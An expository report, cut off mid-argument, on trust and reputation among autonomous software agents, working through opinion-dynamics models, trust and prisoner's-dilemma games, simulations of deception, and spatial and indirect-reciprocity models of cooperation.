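# Trust and reputation among autonomous software agents, and what follows from trusting every neighbour

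## Agents, neighbourhoods and what it means to trust

Software agents often have to work with other agents that they do not control. A program that books freight for one company bargains with programs that sell truck space for others. A program that answers a research question hands part of the work to another firm's program. In each case, the first program must decide whether to rely on the second. The study of trust and reputation among agents covers how programs can make that choice, what evidence they can use, and what happens when they choose badly or do not choose at all. It is part of research on multi-agent systems, which are groups of interacting programs, and it draws on game theory and mathematical models of how opinions spread among people.

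In this report, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, possibly on behalf of an owner. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, acknowledged that no single definition had won general acceptance. The weaker of the two notions they described requires an agent to run without direct human intervention, exchange messages with other agents, respond in time to changes around it, and take the initiative towards its goals. Even a few lines of code in a simulation can meet these conditions, and so can a language-model agent, in which a large language model makes the decisions and writes the messages in ordinary language.

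Trust matters most in open systems. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, in *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, define these as systems that agents can join and leave freely, and in which the agents have different owners with different aims. An agent in such a system should expect some of the others to be unreliable or self-interested. It cannot know everything about its surroundings, and no central authority can control all the participants. The freedom to leave and rejoin also makes cheating easier. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, describe a seller that delivers poor goods, leaves once paid, and later rejoins under a new identity with a clean record. If one company writes and runs every agent, the agents may still break down, but they do not serve competing owners.

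In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect AI agents increasingly to pass tasks to one another. They warn that the agent receiving a task may serve a different person or organisation and have objectives that the sender does not know.

No agent deals with every other agent at once. Researchers represent agents as points in a graph and link two of them when one receives messages from the other or deals with it directly. The neighbourhood of agent i, written N(i), is the set of agents linked to i. *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026) defines N(i) in its opinion model as the set of agents that i observes. Events elsewhere in the graph affect i only if they change what some member of N(i) does or sends.

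Links can run one way. An agent that reads a price feed receives data from the feed's publisher but may never send anything back. For this reason, *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the sources that agent i listens to from the audience that listens to i. In this report, N(i) means the sources when we discuss messages. In other models, links depend on position. Huynh and colleagues scatter their agents over a sphere and count all those within a fixed range of an agent as its neighbours, so an agent that moves gets new neighbours.

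### Trust as an estimate, reputation as a record

Trust is one agent's own estimate of whether another will do what it says, or what others expect of it. Huynh and colleagues treat this estimate as a subjective probability, which the first agent forms before it can monitor the action. Ramchurn and colleagues add that the other agent could gain by defecting, and the truster believes it will behave well anyway. If a neighbour has nothing to gain from failing, the truster only has to judge whether it is competent.

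One agent makes the estimate about one other agent and a particular kind of action. Agent i may trust j while j distrusts i. Agent i may also trust j to deliver parcels on time but have no opinion about j's weather forecasts.

To decide sensibly whether to rely on a neighbour, an agent needs both an estimate of that neighbour and a view of what it stands to win or lose. Jøsang, in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, gives the example of an old rope hanging from a third-floor window. In a fire drill, a person who thinks the rope might snap will refuse to climb down it. In a real fire with no other exit, the same person will use the rope despite still thinking it might snap, because staying inside is now more dangerous. Two agents with identical estimates can therefore reasonably act in opposite ways if their stakes differ.

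Reputation is what a group of agents report about an agent's past behaviour, and many systems sum these reports into a score that everyone can see. In *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, Bergstra and Burgess (2009) describe trust as the expectation that an agent will keep its promise, and reputation as an estimate of that expectation which agents pass to one another. Trust and reputation can differ, as in Jøsang's example, "I trust you despite your bad reputation", which someone might say to an old business partner whom they know better than the public does.

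Both rest on two main kinds of evidence. One is direct experience, the record of an agent's own past dealings with another agent. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, count it among the most valuable sources an agent has, and Jøsang notes that it usually outweighs anything heard second-hand. But an agent can only get it by taking the risk first. A newcomer has none, and in a large open system most pairs of agents have never met.

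The other kind of evidence comes from witnesses, agents that report their experience of a third agent. Witnesses save an agent from having to find everything out for itself, but it must now judge the witness as well as the agent under discussion. These are separate judgements, since someone who is good at recommending mechanics may not be a good mechanic. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt's *On Handling Inaccurate Witness Reports* gives two reasons why a report may mislead. The witness may see things differently from the agent that asked, or it may lie to serve its own interests.

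Honest witnesses can mislead too, if they repeat each other. Suppose A suffers one late delivery from a supplier. A tells B, B tells C, and A also tells C directly. C now has two complaints about one late delivery. Jøsang's remedy is for witnesses to report only first-hand experience.

### What makes trust unconditional

Many models turn trust into a number that an agent uses when it updates its own view. Agent i receives a message from each neighbour j and multiplies it by a trust weight, w(i, j), the share of influence that i gives to j. The weights over all of i's neighbours add up to 1. *The harmonic influence in social networks and its distributed computation* (2016) reads such weights in just this way, as how much agent i trusts agent j. In one common version the update is

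new view of i = α × old view of i + (1 − α) × [sum over j in N(i) of w(i, j) × message from j],

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far i sticks to what it already thought.

Suppose i believes that a journey takes 20 minutes, and α is 0.5. Three neighbours, with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, report 20, 22 and 60 minutes. The weighted sum is 28.8, so i's new view is 24.4 minutes. Now suppose the third neighbour was wildly wrong every time before. If i had used that history to cut the third weight to zero and split the influence evenly between the other two, the sum would have been 21 and the new view 20.5 minutes.

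H(i, j) is the record that agent i could hold on agent j, made up of i's own dealings with j and anything witnesses have said. Trust is conditional when the weight w(i, j) depends on H(i, j), so that good conduct raises the weight or bad conduct lowers it. Trust is unconditional when w(i, j) is the same positive number whatever H(i, j) contains. In *Robust Action Clusters*, Munif and colleagues assume unconditional trust throughout, with a "time-invariant" table of weights. Modellers have often made this assumption, partly because constant weights keep the mathematics tractable.

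The definition concerns what the weight responds to, not its size. An agent that permanently gives a neighbour a weight of 0.05 trusts it very little, but unconditionally. A weight that changes on a fixed timetable, for example by shrinking a little each round for every neighbour, also counts as unconditional here, because nothing the neighbour does can affect it. Marsh, who built an early computational model of trust, used "blind trust" differently, to describe a level of trust. As Abbass, Leu and Merrick (2016) explain in *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy*, he let trust range from −1 up to but not including 1, because he thought an agent at 1 would have stopped reasoning about the situation.

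Scepticism does not make trust conditional either. In their model of strategic communication, Munif and colleagues compare receivers that take each message at face value with receivers that correct for the senders' known tendency to exaggerate. The sceptical receivers are harder to fool, but they apply a correction worked out in advance and keep the same trust weights regardless of how a particular sender has behaved in earlier rounds.

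*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) uses "conditional" for trust that varies with the skill a task requires, so that an agent might have separate scores for coding and translation. Here, the word describes trust that varies with the neighbour's conduct, regardless of how many scores each agent has.

Trust weights fit messages best. Agents also rely on each other in ways that involve no averaging, and in those cases the constant is the probability of helping or of saying yes. For example, an agent that runs a warehouse might believe a neighbour's report that a supplier has run out of stock, and reorder elsewhere without checking. It might cooperate with another neighbour by lending it a truck, even though that neighbour has never lent anything back. It might grant a third neighbour's request for the customer list. Its trust is unconditional in each case if it would have done the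 same whatever the neighbour had done before.

The damage from misplaced trust varies. An agent that trusts a false report ends up with a false belief, which it may pass on to its own audience. If it cooperates with a neighbour that doesn't reciprocate, it loses resources. If it carries out a bad request, it may use its access and permissions in ways that harm its owner, and the loss has no obvious limit.

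Two of these forms correspond to long-standing assumptions about other agents. Wooldridge and Jennings list "veracity", the assumption that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information, and "benevolence", the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and so always try to do what others ask. Where veracity holds, believing every neighbour exposes an agent only to honest mistakes. Where benevolence holds, granting every neighbour's request carries a similarly limited risk. The designer of an open system has no grounds to assume either.

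Tomašev and colleagues find something close to built-in benevolence in current AI systems. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They write that a language model complies as long as the request does not trigger a safety filter or break the model's system instructions. Such a filter examines only the request, so the requester's history plays no part unless something else records who has asked for what. When A delegates to B and B to C, a harmful request can pass from A to C without being questioned.

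An agent can also mix the two kinds of trust. In Huynh and colleagues' simulation, customers choose a service provider by its record, which is conditional trust, but the simulation assumes that every agent shares its ratings honestly.

### Two games that put numbers on trust

Game theory supplies two small models of what an agent risks by trusting. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* gives a simple version in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other agent a benefit b, and a defector does neither. The game is a dilemma whenever b > c > 0. Let b be 3 and c be 1. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is its neighbour's.

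| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The agent is 1 better off defecting, whatever the neighbour does. The same is true for the neighbour, so if both reason this way, they get 0 when they could have got 2 by cooperating.

Over ten rounds of the game, an agent that always cooperates with a neighbour that always defects loses 10 while the neighbour gains 30, and its behaviour gives the neighbour no reason to stop. If it had stopped cooperating after the first defection, it would have lost only 1. Never cooperating avoids losses, but two agents that do this finish with 0 each, while two that always cooperate finish with 20 each. Even against an agent that cooperates until its partner defects, an agent that always defects gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

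In the trust game, also called the investment game, the players move in turn, so only the first to move is at risk. The game comes from a 1995 experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe. In the version described on the *Investment Game* page of EconPort, a teaching site, each player starts with $10. The truster can give any part of its money to the trustee, and the amount triples before the trustee receives it. The trustee then decides how much to return.

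If the truster sends all $10, it holds nothing and the trustee holds $40. If the trustee then returns $15, the truster has $15 and the trustee has $25, so both have gained. But a trustee that cares only about its own money returns nothing, and a truster that foresees this sends nothing. Both then stay at $10, and together they miss out on the extra $20 that the transfer would have created.

This game also shows how an estimate of the other party's honesty affects the decision. Suppose an honest trustee returns $15 and a dishonest one returns nothing. A truster that cares only about its average takings does better by sending the $10 if the chance of honesty is above two in three, because two thirds of $15 is $10. If an honest trustee returns $20 instead, the truster breaks even when the chance is one in two. As with the rope, the estimate needed to justify trust depends on the terms.

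If half the trustees are dishonest, a truster that always sends its $10 ends with $7.50 on average, less than the $10 it would have kept by never sending anything. A truster that could identify the honest trustees and send money only to them would average $12.50. If nine trustees in ten are honest, always trusting yields $13.50 on average, never trusting $10 and perfect discrimination $14.50. Perfect discrimination is then worth only $1 more per dealing than always trusting, so an agent that had to spend more than that on gathering evidence would do better to trust everyone. Whether unconditional trust is foolish therefore depends a good deal on who else is in the system, and in an open system that can change from one day to the next.

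To discriminate between neighbours, an agent also needs information about each one. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe kept their players anonymous and had them play only once, to exclude reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. A truster in that position can know how people behave in general, but it has no record of the trustee it faces. An agent can base its trust on a neighbour's conduct only if it meets that neighbour again or hears from others who have met it, and can recognise it when they next meet.

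## Simulated agents that believe every neighbour (from 1974)

In many simulations, agents meet the same neighbours every round and could easily keep records on them, but never do. Each agent believes whatever its neighbours send, to the same degree every time. The American statistician Morris DeGroot published the best-known model of this kind in 1974, wanting a simple way for a panel of experts to merge their probability estimates into one. As Proskurnikov and Tempo explain in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), each expert repeatedly revises their estimate using those of a few trusted colleagues, without needing to see the whole group's opinions. The experts all wanted a consensus, so DeGroot had little reason to worry about lies.

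In each round, every agent updates its view by weighted averaging, as described earlier. For the whole group, the update is

x(t+1) = W x(t),

where x(t) is the list of all the agents' views in round t and W is the table of trust weights. Row i holds agent i's weights, which here include the weight on its own view and still add up to 1. The table never changes, so trust is unconditional.

If every agent gives some weight to its own view, the views eventually settle. They settle on a single value, from any starting point, exactly when at least one agent can influence all the others, directly or through a chain of links. Two groups with no link between them will each agree internally but usually not with each other. Without self-weight, views can oscillate endlessly. For example, two agents that each fully adopt the other's last view will swap views for ever.

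Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that whether the views converge depends only on who listens to whom, not on the exact weights. The same theorem guarantees agreement even if the agents started with fabrications instead of good measurements.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, want to know how many hours a sea crossing takes. A and C listen to B, but not to each other.

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
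|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Agents A, B and C start with estimates of 20, 24 and 28 hours. After one round they hold 22, 24 and 26, and after two rounds 23, 24 and 25. The gap between A and C halves each round, and all three approach 24.

The starting estimates do not count equally towards this result. An agent's share of the consensus is the sum of the shares of all the agents that listen to it, including itself, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives it. For A, this means p(A) = 1/2 × p(A) + 1/4 × p(B), so A's share is half of B's, and so is C's. Since the shares add up to 1, they are 1/4 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/4 for C.

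If B lies once, at the start, by reporting 44 hours instead of 24, and then follows the averaging rule, the group settles on 34 hours. B's 20-hour lie moves the outcome by 10 hours, half its size. A lie of the same size from A would have moved it by only 5. Later rounds do not correct the error, because the agents never measure the crossing again and only average numbers that already contain the lie. After two rounds the views are 33, 34 and 35, and B appears moderate because its view is the middle one.

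B can also gain influence by giving its neighbours less weight. If B weighted all three agents equally, its share would be 3/7, as Proskurnikov and Tempo work out for this case. If it instead kept 0.9 for itself and gave 0.05 to each neighbour, its share would rise to 5/6. If it gave itself all the weight, it would be a stubborn agent, and the other two would end up with its view.

### Why modellers hold trust constant

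The oldest reason is mathematical. With constant weights the update is linear, so the outcome after a hundred rounds depends on the hundredth power of W, and the theory of such powers is well developed. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, call this the classical model. When the weights depend on the opinions themselves, the model is nonlinear and much of that theory no longer applies. They describe analysing such models in full generality as "completely hopeless", and rely largely on simulation for the special case they study.

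Agents may also fail to agree when their weights change on a fixed schedule. In an example from Hegselmann and Krause, one agent never listens to a second, while the second listens to the first a little less each round. If the second agent's weight on the first is 1/t in round t, starting from round 2, it still ends up agreeing with the first. If the weight is 1/t², it gets only halfway there, because the weight shrinks to zero too fast. Proskurnikov and Tempo reported in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) that researchers had found only sufficient conditions for convergence with changing weights. These conditions guarantee that views settle, but views may also settle when the conditions are not met.

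Holding trust fixed makes a model easier to analyse, which is a good reason to do it when studying how the pattern of links shapes agreement among honest agents. But the proofs cover only agents whose trust never changes in response to what they learn, so they don't support claims about agents that meet liars.

Modellers also fix trust so that they can study one factor at a time. If trust, links and honesty all varied at once, it would be hard to tell which had caused a result. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the assumption that everyone behaves identically as a simplification common to most of the field's models. Fixing a factor is reasonable as a first step, provided that someone later varies it and checks whether the result still holds.

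Another reason simulated agents believe every neighbour is a lack of data on deception. To add deception to a model, its designer must decide how often agents lie, how large the lies are, what a liar gains and how likely others are to catch it. There are few measurements to base these choices on. Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, reviewed 71 trust management papers from three artificial intelligence conferences between 2002 and 2012, and found that more than 80% used simulation to test their models. Real datasets often do not record what users intended, so a researcher cannot tell a liar from someone who made a mistake. Companies are also reluctant to release such data because of privacy and trade secrets.

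A model that leaves out deception sets the rate of lying at zero, which is probably the least plausible value in an open system. A modeller who has no data, and sensibly wants to avoid inventing a rate, can run the model across a range of rates and report where the conclusion changes.

Constant trust is easiest to justify in a system with a single owner. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe mobile robots that coordinate their movements using the averaging rule, with positions in place of opinions. Each robot moves towards a weighted average of the positions it observes, until all the robots lie within the area marked out by a few leaders. The owner still needs protection against broken sensors and intruders who take control of a robot, but otherwise does not need the robots to guard against deliberate deception by each other.

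### What trust researchers assumed

Researchers who set out to make trust conditional still made many assumptions. Yu divides the common ones into those the field regards as essential and those that only make particular models easier to run. The essential assumptions are that agents are self-interested, that each agent being judged has an identity (which it can discard), and that every agent prefers the most trustworthy partner available. The simplifying assumptions include that an interaction either succeeds or fails, that the trusting agent knows the result immediately, and that most reports from third parties are reliable.

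Under that last assumption, an agent may judge each seller carefully by its record yet unconditionally trust what the majority of witnesses say about it. This works if liars are few and act separately, but fails if they are in the majority. In an open system, one agent may be able to create that majority by opening many accounts. Yu notes that some researchers had dropped the assumption by 2005.

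Another assumption on the list is that a provider can serve any number of requests without its service getting worse. Yu dropped this assumption and found a problem with the conditional rule. If every agent picks the provider with the best reputation, that provider may receive more work than it can handle. Its service slows, its customers rate it lower, and it loses its reputation although it never cheated anyone.

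### When trust depends on agreement

Opinion modellers let trust vary for a different reason. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson observed that a very wide range of models predicted eventual universal agreement, while real communities stay divided. He asked what assumptions would produce a lasting split. One answer was that people stop listening to those whose views are too far from their own.

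Hegselmann and Krause turned this into a rule that they call bounded confidence. Views lie between 0 and 1, and each agent has a threshold, ε. In each round,

x(i, t+1) = the average of x(j, t) over all agents j for which |x(i, t) − x(j, t)| ≤ ε.

The average includes agent i itself. Every agent within the threshold gets the same weight and everyone outside it gets none.

Six agents start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with a threshold of 0.2. Each agent is within reach of the next, so a chain connects the whole group. If the agents kept listening to these first neighbours with equal weights, they would all end up at 0.5. Under bounded confidence, the two end agents have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards, reaching 0.1 and 0.9 after one round. The agents crowding together on each side then draw the middle agents outwards. After five rounds, the two middle agents are about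 0.24 apart and stop listening to each other. The agents finish in two groups of three, at about 0.33 and 0.67.

Hegselmann and Krause ran the rule with 625 agents whose views started at random. In single runs from the same starting views, a threshold of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, one of 0.15 produced two camps, and one of 0.25 led to consensus. They then tried 40 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.4, with 50 runs at each, and found the same progression from many opinions to a few and then to one. Once a gap between neighbouring groups exceeds the threshold, it never closes, because neither group influences the other and no agent holds a view in between.

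Bounded confidence protects an agent against crude lies. An agent that believes a journey takes 20 minutes, and has a threshold of 5 minutes, will ignore a neighbour that reports 60, even without a record of that neighbour's past errors. But it will also ignore the neighbour if the road has just closed and 60 minutes is right.

A more careful liar can get past the threshold. Suppose agent i has a threshold of 0.2 and listens to one neighbour, which always reports a view exactly 0.2 above i's own. Agent i moves up by 0.1 every round and never stops listening, because the reports are always within the threshold. The weight i gives the neighbour depends only on how close the reported view is to i's own, not on the neighbour's honesty or past accuracy.

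For matters of taste, agreement is much better evidence. In *Personalised and Dynamic Trust in Social Networks*, Walter, Battiston and Schweitzer (2009) designed a recommender system in which agents rate books, music or films as good or bad. After following a neighbour's rating, an agent scores the advice +1 if it shares the neighbour's opinion and −1 if it holds the opposite one, then adjusts its trust in that neighbour. The method assumes that agents connected by trust are like-minded. This is sensible here, because someone who wants a film they will enjoy should listen to people who like the same films, but it would be a poor basis for choosing whom to believe about the length of a journey.

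### Honest scientists who stop believing each other

The opinions in these models are neither true nor false, which makes it easier for disagreement to last. When there is a fact to discover, one might expect evidence to bring the camps together. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) note in *Scientific Polarization* that this happens in a later version of bounded confidence, where all the agents eventually reach the truth if each is drawn even slightly towards it.

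In their own model, agents run experiments. The model builds on work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, which the philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted in 2007 to study how scientists reach consensus. Each agent chooses between two actions. Action A is known to succeed half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, but the agents know only that its success rate is either slightly higher or slightly lower than A's. Each agent holds a credence, a number between 0 and 1, for how likely it thinks B is to be better. It performs B if its credence is at least 0.5 and A otherwise. It tries the action a fixed number of times and shares the results with its neighbours. All the agents then update their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

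In this basic version, agents believe their neighbours' data completely, but that does not guarantee that they find the truth. Trying A provides no new information, because everyone already knows how often it works. If a run of unlucky results pushes every agent's credence below 0.5, they all stop testing B and never discover the mistake.

O'Connor and Weatherall changed how agents treat evidence from others. The further a neighbour's credence is from the agent's own, the less certain the agent is about the neighbour's data. To update on uncertain evidence, the agent uses a rule devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

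new credence = q × (credence if the report is true) + (1 − q) × (credence if the report is false),

where q is how likely the agent considers the report to be true.

For example, suppose B works either 60% or 40% of the time, and an agent's credence that B is better is 0.3. A neighbour reports one trial of B, which succeeded. If the agent fully believes the report, its credence rises to about 0.39. If it gives the report a probability q of 73% of being true, its credence rises to about 0.35. Before the report, the agent would have put the chance of a success at 46%, so if q is also 46%, its credence stays at 0.3.

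O'Connor and Weatherall found that groups that discounted evidence in this way could split into lasting camps, and that their beliefs were typically less accurate as a result. The split can last because agents that favour A no longer test B. The only new evidence about B then comes from agents that favour B, and the first camp discounts their evidence. This can happen even though no agent lies or hides data, and all the agents want the same thing.

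This work draws on a real dispute over "chronic Lyme disease". Most doctors think that patients with this diagnosis have either lasting damage from an earlier infection or a different illness, and they cite controlled trials that found no benefit from long courses of antibiotics. A minority believe that the infection persists and that long treatment works. Each side can read the other's studies, but the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority think the majority are influenced by industry.

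In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor extended the mechanism to agents that hold several beliefs at once. In their network, everyone sees everyone else's evidence, so missing links cannot explain the divisions. In a talk also called *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor said this kind of mistrust can produce "factions" and often harms a group's ability to produce knowledge.

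These results show that distrust does harm even when everyone is honest, but not that believing everyone is the better policy in general. All the evidence in the model is genuine, so discounting it throws away good information without preventing any fraud. A fair comparison would include some agents that fabricate results. It would also test a discount based on whether a neighbour's earlier results had held up, since disagreement is a poor indicator of a bad record. The agents in the Lyme dispute might still end up divided under such a rule, but each side would consider evidence from doctors on the other side who had good records.

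### White lies and self-serving lies

Iñiguez, Govezensky and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Deception in Social Networks*, put liars into a network to find out whether lies between pairs of agents could break up a whole community. They distinguished white lies, which benefit the listener, from what they call antisocial lies, which serve the liar at the listener's expense or are meant to hurt.

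Each agent j has a true opinion x(j) between −1 and 1, which it keeps private. It also has a public opinion y(j), the average of what it tells its neighbours. When j speaks to i, it tells the truth if the two have a neighbour in common. Otherwise, it sends

message from j to i = τ × x(j) ± (1 − τ) × y(i),

where τ is the level of honesty, from 0 to 1. With a plus sign, j shifts its message towards what i appears to think, which is a white lie. With a minus sign, j shifts it towards the opposite, which counts as an antisocial lie. The listener's opinion then changes in response to its neighbours' messages and to the public opinions of agents further away.

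Links strengthen or weaken at a rate proportional to

|(x(i) + x(j))/2 + 3(y(i) + y(j))/2| − 1.

Public opinions count three times as much as private ones. Two agents with opposite private opinions strengthen their link at a rate of 2 if both publicly take the same extreme position. If their public positions are also opposite, the rate is −1. A link breaks when its weight reaches zero. From time to time, the simulation replaces broken links with new ones, giving priority to agents with few links.

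Antisocial lies changed the network far more than white lies did. When τ was 1/2, white lies left two large communities with weak links between them. When τ was 0, these split into small, close groups still connected by dishonest agents. Antisocial lies produced a much sparser network of small communities at τ = 1/2, and left almost every agent alone at τ = 0. Slightly fewer agents remained undecided as white lies increased, while antisocial lies left more undecided. Moderately deceptive agents often connected honest groups, and the most dishonest ended up on the margins.

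The contrast follows quite directly from the rules, because apparent agreement strengthens a link, and white lies create apparent agreement while antisocial lies destroy it. The simulation adds information about the shape of the resulting network, but it could hardly have shown white lies to be more destructive than antisocial ones.

The formula is also an odd description of a self-serving lie. Suppose that j's true opinion is 0.8, i appears to hold −0.4, and τ is 1/2. The white lie is then 0.2 and the antisocial lie is 0.6, so the antisocial lie is closer to the truth. The liar also gains nothing from it, since the model has no money or goods to win. A real swindler would want to seem agreeable, so this model would class most of what a swindler says as white lies.

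The listeners are as trusting as DeGroot's experts. A weak link eventually breaks, but until then the listener accepts its neighbour's messages without discounting them. The rule for links also depends on private opinions that the other agent cannot see. Iñiguez and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed each population's type of lying in advance and left out any way for successful behaviour to spread.

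In a follow-up study, *Dynamics of deceptive interactions in social networks* (Barrio, Govezensky and colleagues, 2015), each agent decides whether to lie every time it speaks by comparing the gains and losses from honesty with those from lying. Lying can weaken the agent's links by an amount that depends on how tolerant the society is. In these simulations, many agents told white lies constantly, while antisocial lies were rare and did not last. Removing the punishment for lying slightly reduced the proportion of liars, which surprised the researchers.

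The scarcity of antisocial lies is weak evidence about real agents, because Barrio and colleagues had to choose the payoffs themselves. In their formula, a liar benefits by staying close to its own public opinion and by imitating the neighbour it is speaking to. It gains nothing by misleading a neighbour about, say, the quality of goods for sale. They also set the coefficient for the penalty on lying to 4, because that value balanced the two sides. Other modellers leave deception out because such numbers have not been measured. Six years later, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The evolution of deception* that researchers still did not understand how deception emerges in a society under competitive pressure.

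Studies of people suggest that the models also leave out one way that lying harms the liar. *Deception is associated with reduced social connection* (Sprigings, Brown and ten Brinke, 2023) reports on 776 people in video conversations, 416 in an experiment with text conversations and 399 in a survey. People who lied tended to assume that others were lying too, and this made it harder for them to form connections, even when nobody detected their lies. In both deception models, an agent that lies goes on believing its neighbours exactly as before.

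## Simulated agents that cooperate with every neighbour (from 1992)

*Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (1992), by the theoretical biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May, describes simulated agents that always cooperate and survive among defectors because each deals only with the agents next to it. They survive even though an agent gives something up each time it helps a neighbour, which seems to make helping everyone harder to sustain than believing everyone.

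Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, works through a version of this model. Each agent occupies one cell of a square grid and has the eight surrounding cells as neighbours. In every round it plays the prisoner's dilemma with all eight and makes the same move against each. Two cooperators earn 1 point each. When a defector plays a cooperator, the defector earns T points and the cooperator earns nothing, where T, the temptation to defect, is greater than 1. Two defectors earn almost nothing.

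Each cell then adopts the move of whichever cell had the highest total among itself and its neighbours. All the cells update at once, and they keep no record of how their neighbours treated them. A cooperator switches to defection only when a neighbouring defector had the highest total, and it then defects against all its neighbours, even those that always cooperated with it.

A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears after one round, but a block of nine cooperators can spread. The table shows such a block (C) surrounded by defectors (D), with each cell's total when T is 1.6.

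| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D 1.6 | D 3.2 | D 4.8 | D 3.2 | D 1.6 |
| 2 | D 3.2 | C 3 | C 5 | C 3 | D 3.2 |
| 3 | D 4.8 | C 5 | C 8 | C 5 | D 4.8 |
| 4 | D 3.2 | C 3 | C 5 | C 3 | D 3.2 |
| 5 | D 1.6 | D 3.2 | D 4.8 | D 3.2 | D 1.6 |

The central cooperator scores 8 points, more than any defector, and the other eight cooperators all touch it, so all nine keep cooperating. Each of the 12 defectors along the sides touches a cooperator with 5 points and no defector with more than 4.8, so it switches to cooperation. For the four defectors in the corners of the table, the highest-scoring neighbouring cooperator has 3 points and the highest-scoring neighbouring defector has 3.2, so they keep defecting. The block of cooperators grows from 9 cells to 21.

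The same comparisons give the outcome for other values of T. Below 3/2, the corner cells switch too and the block grows as a square. Between 3/2 and 5/3, it grows along its sides, as in the table. Between 5/3 and 8/3, it neither grows nor shrinks, and above 8/3 it vanishes in two rounds.

As defectors spread, they have fewer cooperators to exploit. A single defector among cooperators earns 8T, and all its neighbours copy it. This makes a block of nine defectors, where the central one has no cooperators left to exploit and each corner one earns 5T. The cooperators around the block also have cooperating neighbours that earn 8, so the block can grow only if 5T is more than 8, which requires T to be above 8/5. Nowak finds that cooperators dominate when T is below 8/5 and defectors dominate when it is above 5/3. In the narrow range between, clusters of both kinds keep growing and breaking up,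 and about 30% of cells cooperate at any time.

This is the strongest case for trusting a whole neighbourhood. The cooperators need no memory, names or reports, and they survive because they mostly meet each other. But the temptation to defect has to be modest. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a cooperator in the middle of a side scores 7 and the defector facing it scores 9, so the block cannot grow. It survives because its centre scores 16.

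Noise in either the update rule or the grid also tends to shrink the range in which clusters of cooperators survive, according to the game theory tutorial on EvoLudo. Nowak shows a block of nine cooperators still spreading at T = 1.59 when cells update one at a time in random order, but he notes that random updating roughens the straight edges along which cooperators do best.

The model also assumes that cells see their neighbours' true payoffs. Suppose the defector in the middle of the top row claimed 9 points instead of 4.8 and kept defecting. The three cooperators below it, a third of the block, would all copy it. The assumption does little harm in biology, because a successful organism has more offspring whether or not its neighbours can see its success. Software agents would have to measure their neighbours' earnings or ask for them.

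They would also have to copy each other. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) put 400 agents on a grid and replaced copying with reinforcement learning, in which each agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase its own reward. The agents could see their four neighbours' past moves, but cooperation stayed below 25%, even when an exploited cooperator lost nothing, as in Nowak's version. The smaller neighbourhood probably doesn't explain this, since Nowak's copying agents can also sustain cooperation with four neighbours. The clusters seem to depend on agents imitating the most successful agent nearby, which an agent that learns only from its own rewards has no reason to do.

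### Helping strangers with a good reputation

Clusters depend on agents keeping the same neighbours. In many open systems two agents rarely meet twice, so an agent cannot expect the one it helps to return the favour. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled indirect reciprocity, in which a different agent returns the favour.

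In the model, the computer repeatedly picks two agents at random, a donor and a recipient. The donor can give up an amount c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. Every agent has a public image score, which starts at 0, rises by 1 when the agent helps and falls by 1 when it refuses. Each agent has a threshold, k, and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to 5, so an agent with a threshold of −5 helps everyone and one with a threshold of 6 helps nobody.

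Nowak and Sigmund ran this simulation with 100 agents, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1. Agents left offspring in proportion to their earnings, and the offspring inherited their parents' thresholds. Each agent took part in only 2.5 interactions per generation on average. After 166 generations every agent had a threshold of 0, the strictest threshold that still allows an agent to help newcomers.

A donor in a real system will not know everyone's score. It knows the recipient's score with probability q. To find how large q must be, Nowak and Sigmund used a simpler version in which an agent's reputation is good if it helped the last time it was a donor and bad if it refused. Discriminators help unless they know that the recipient is bad. In a population of discriminators with one defector, we can then compare what each type earns from one turn as donor and one as recipient.

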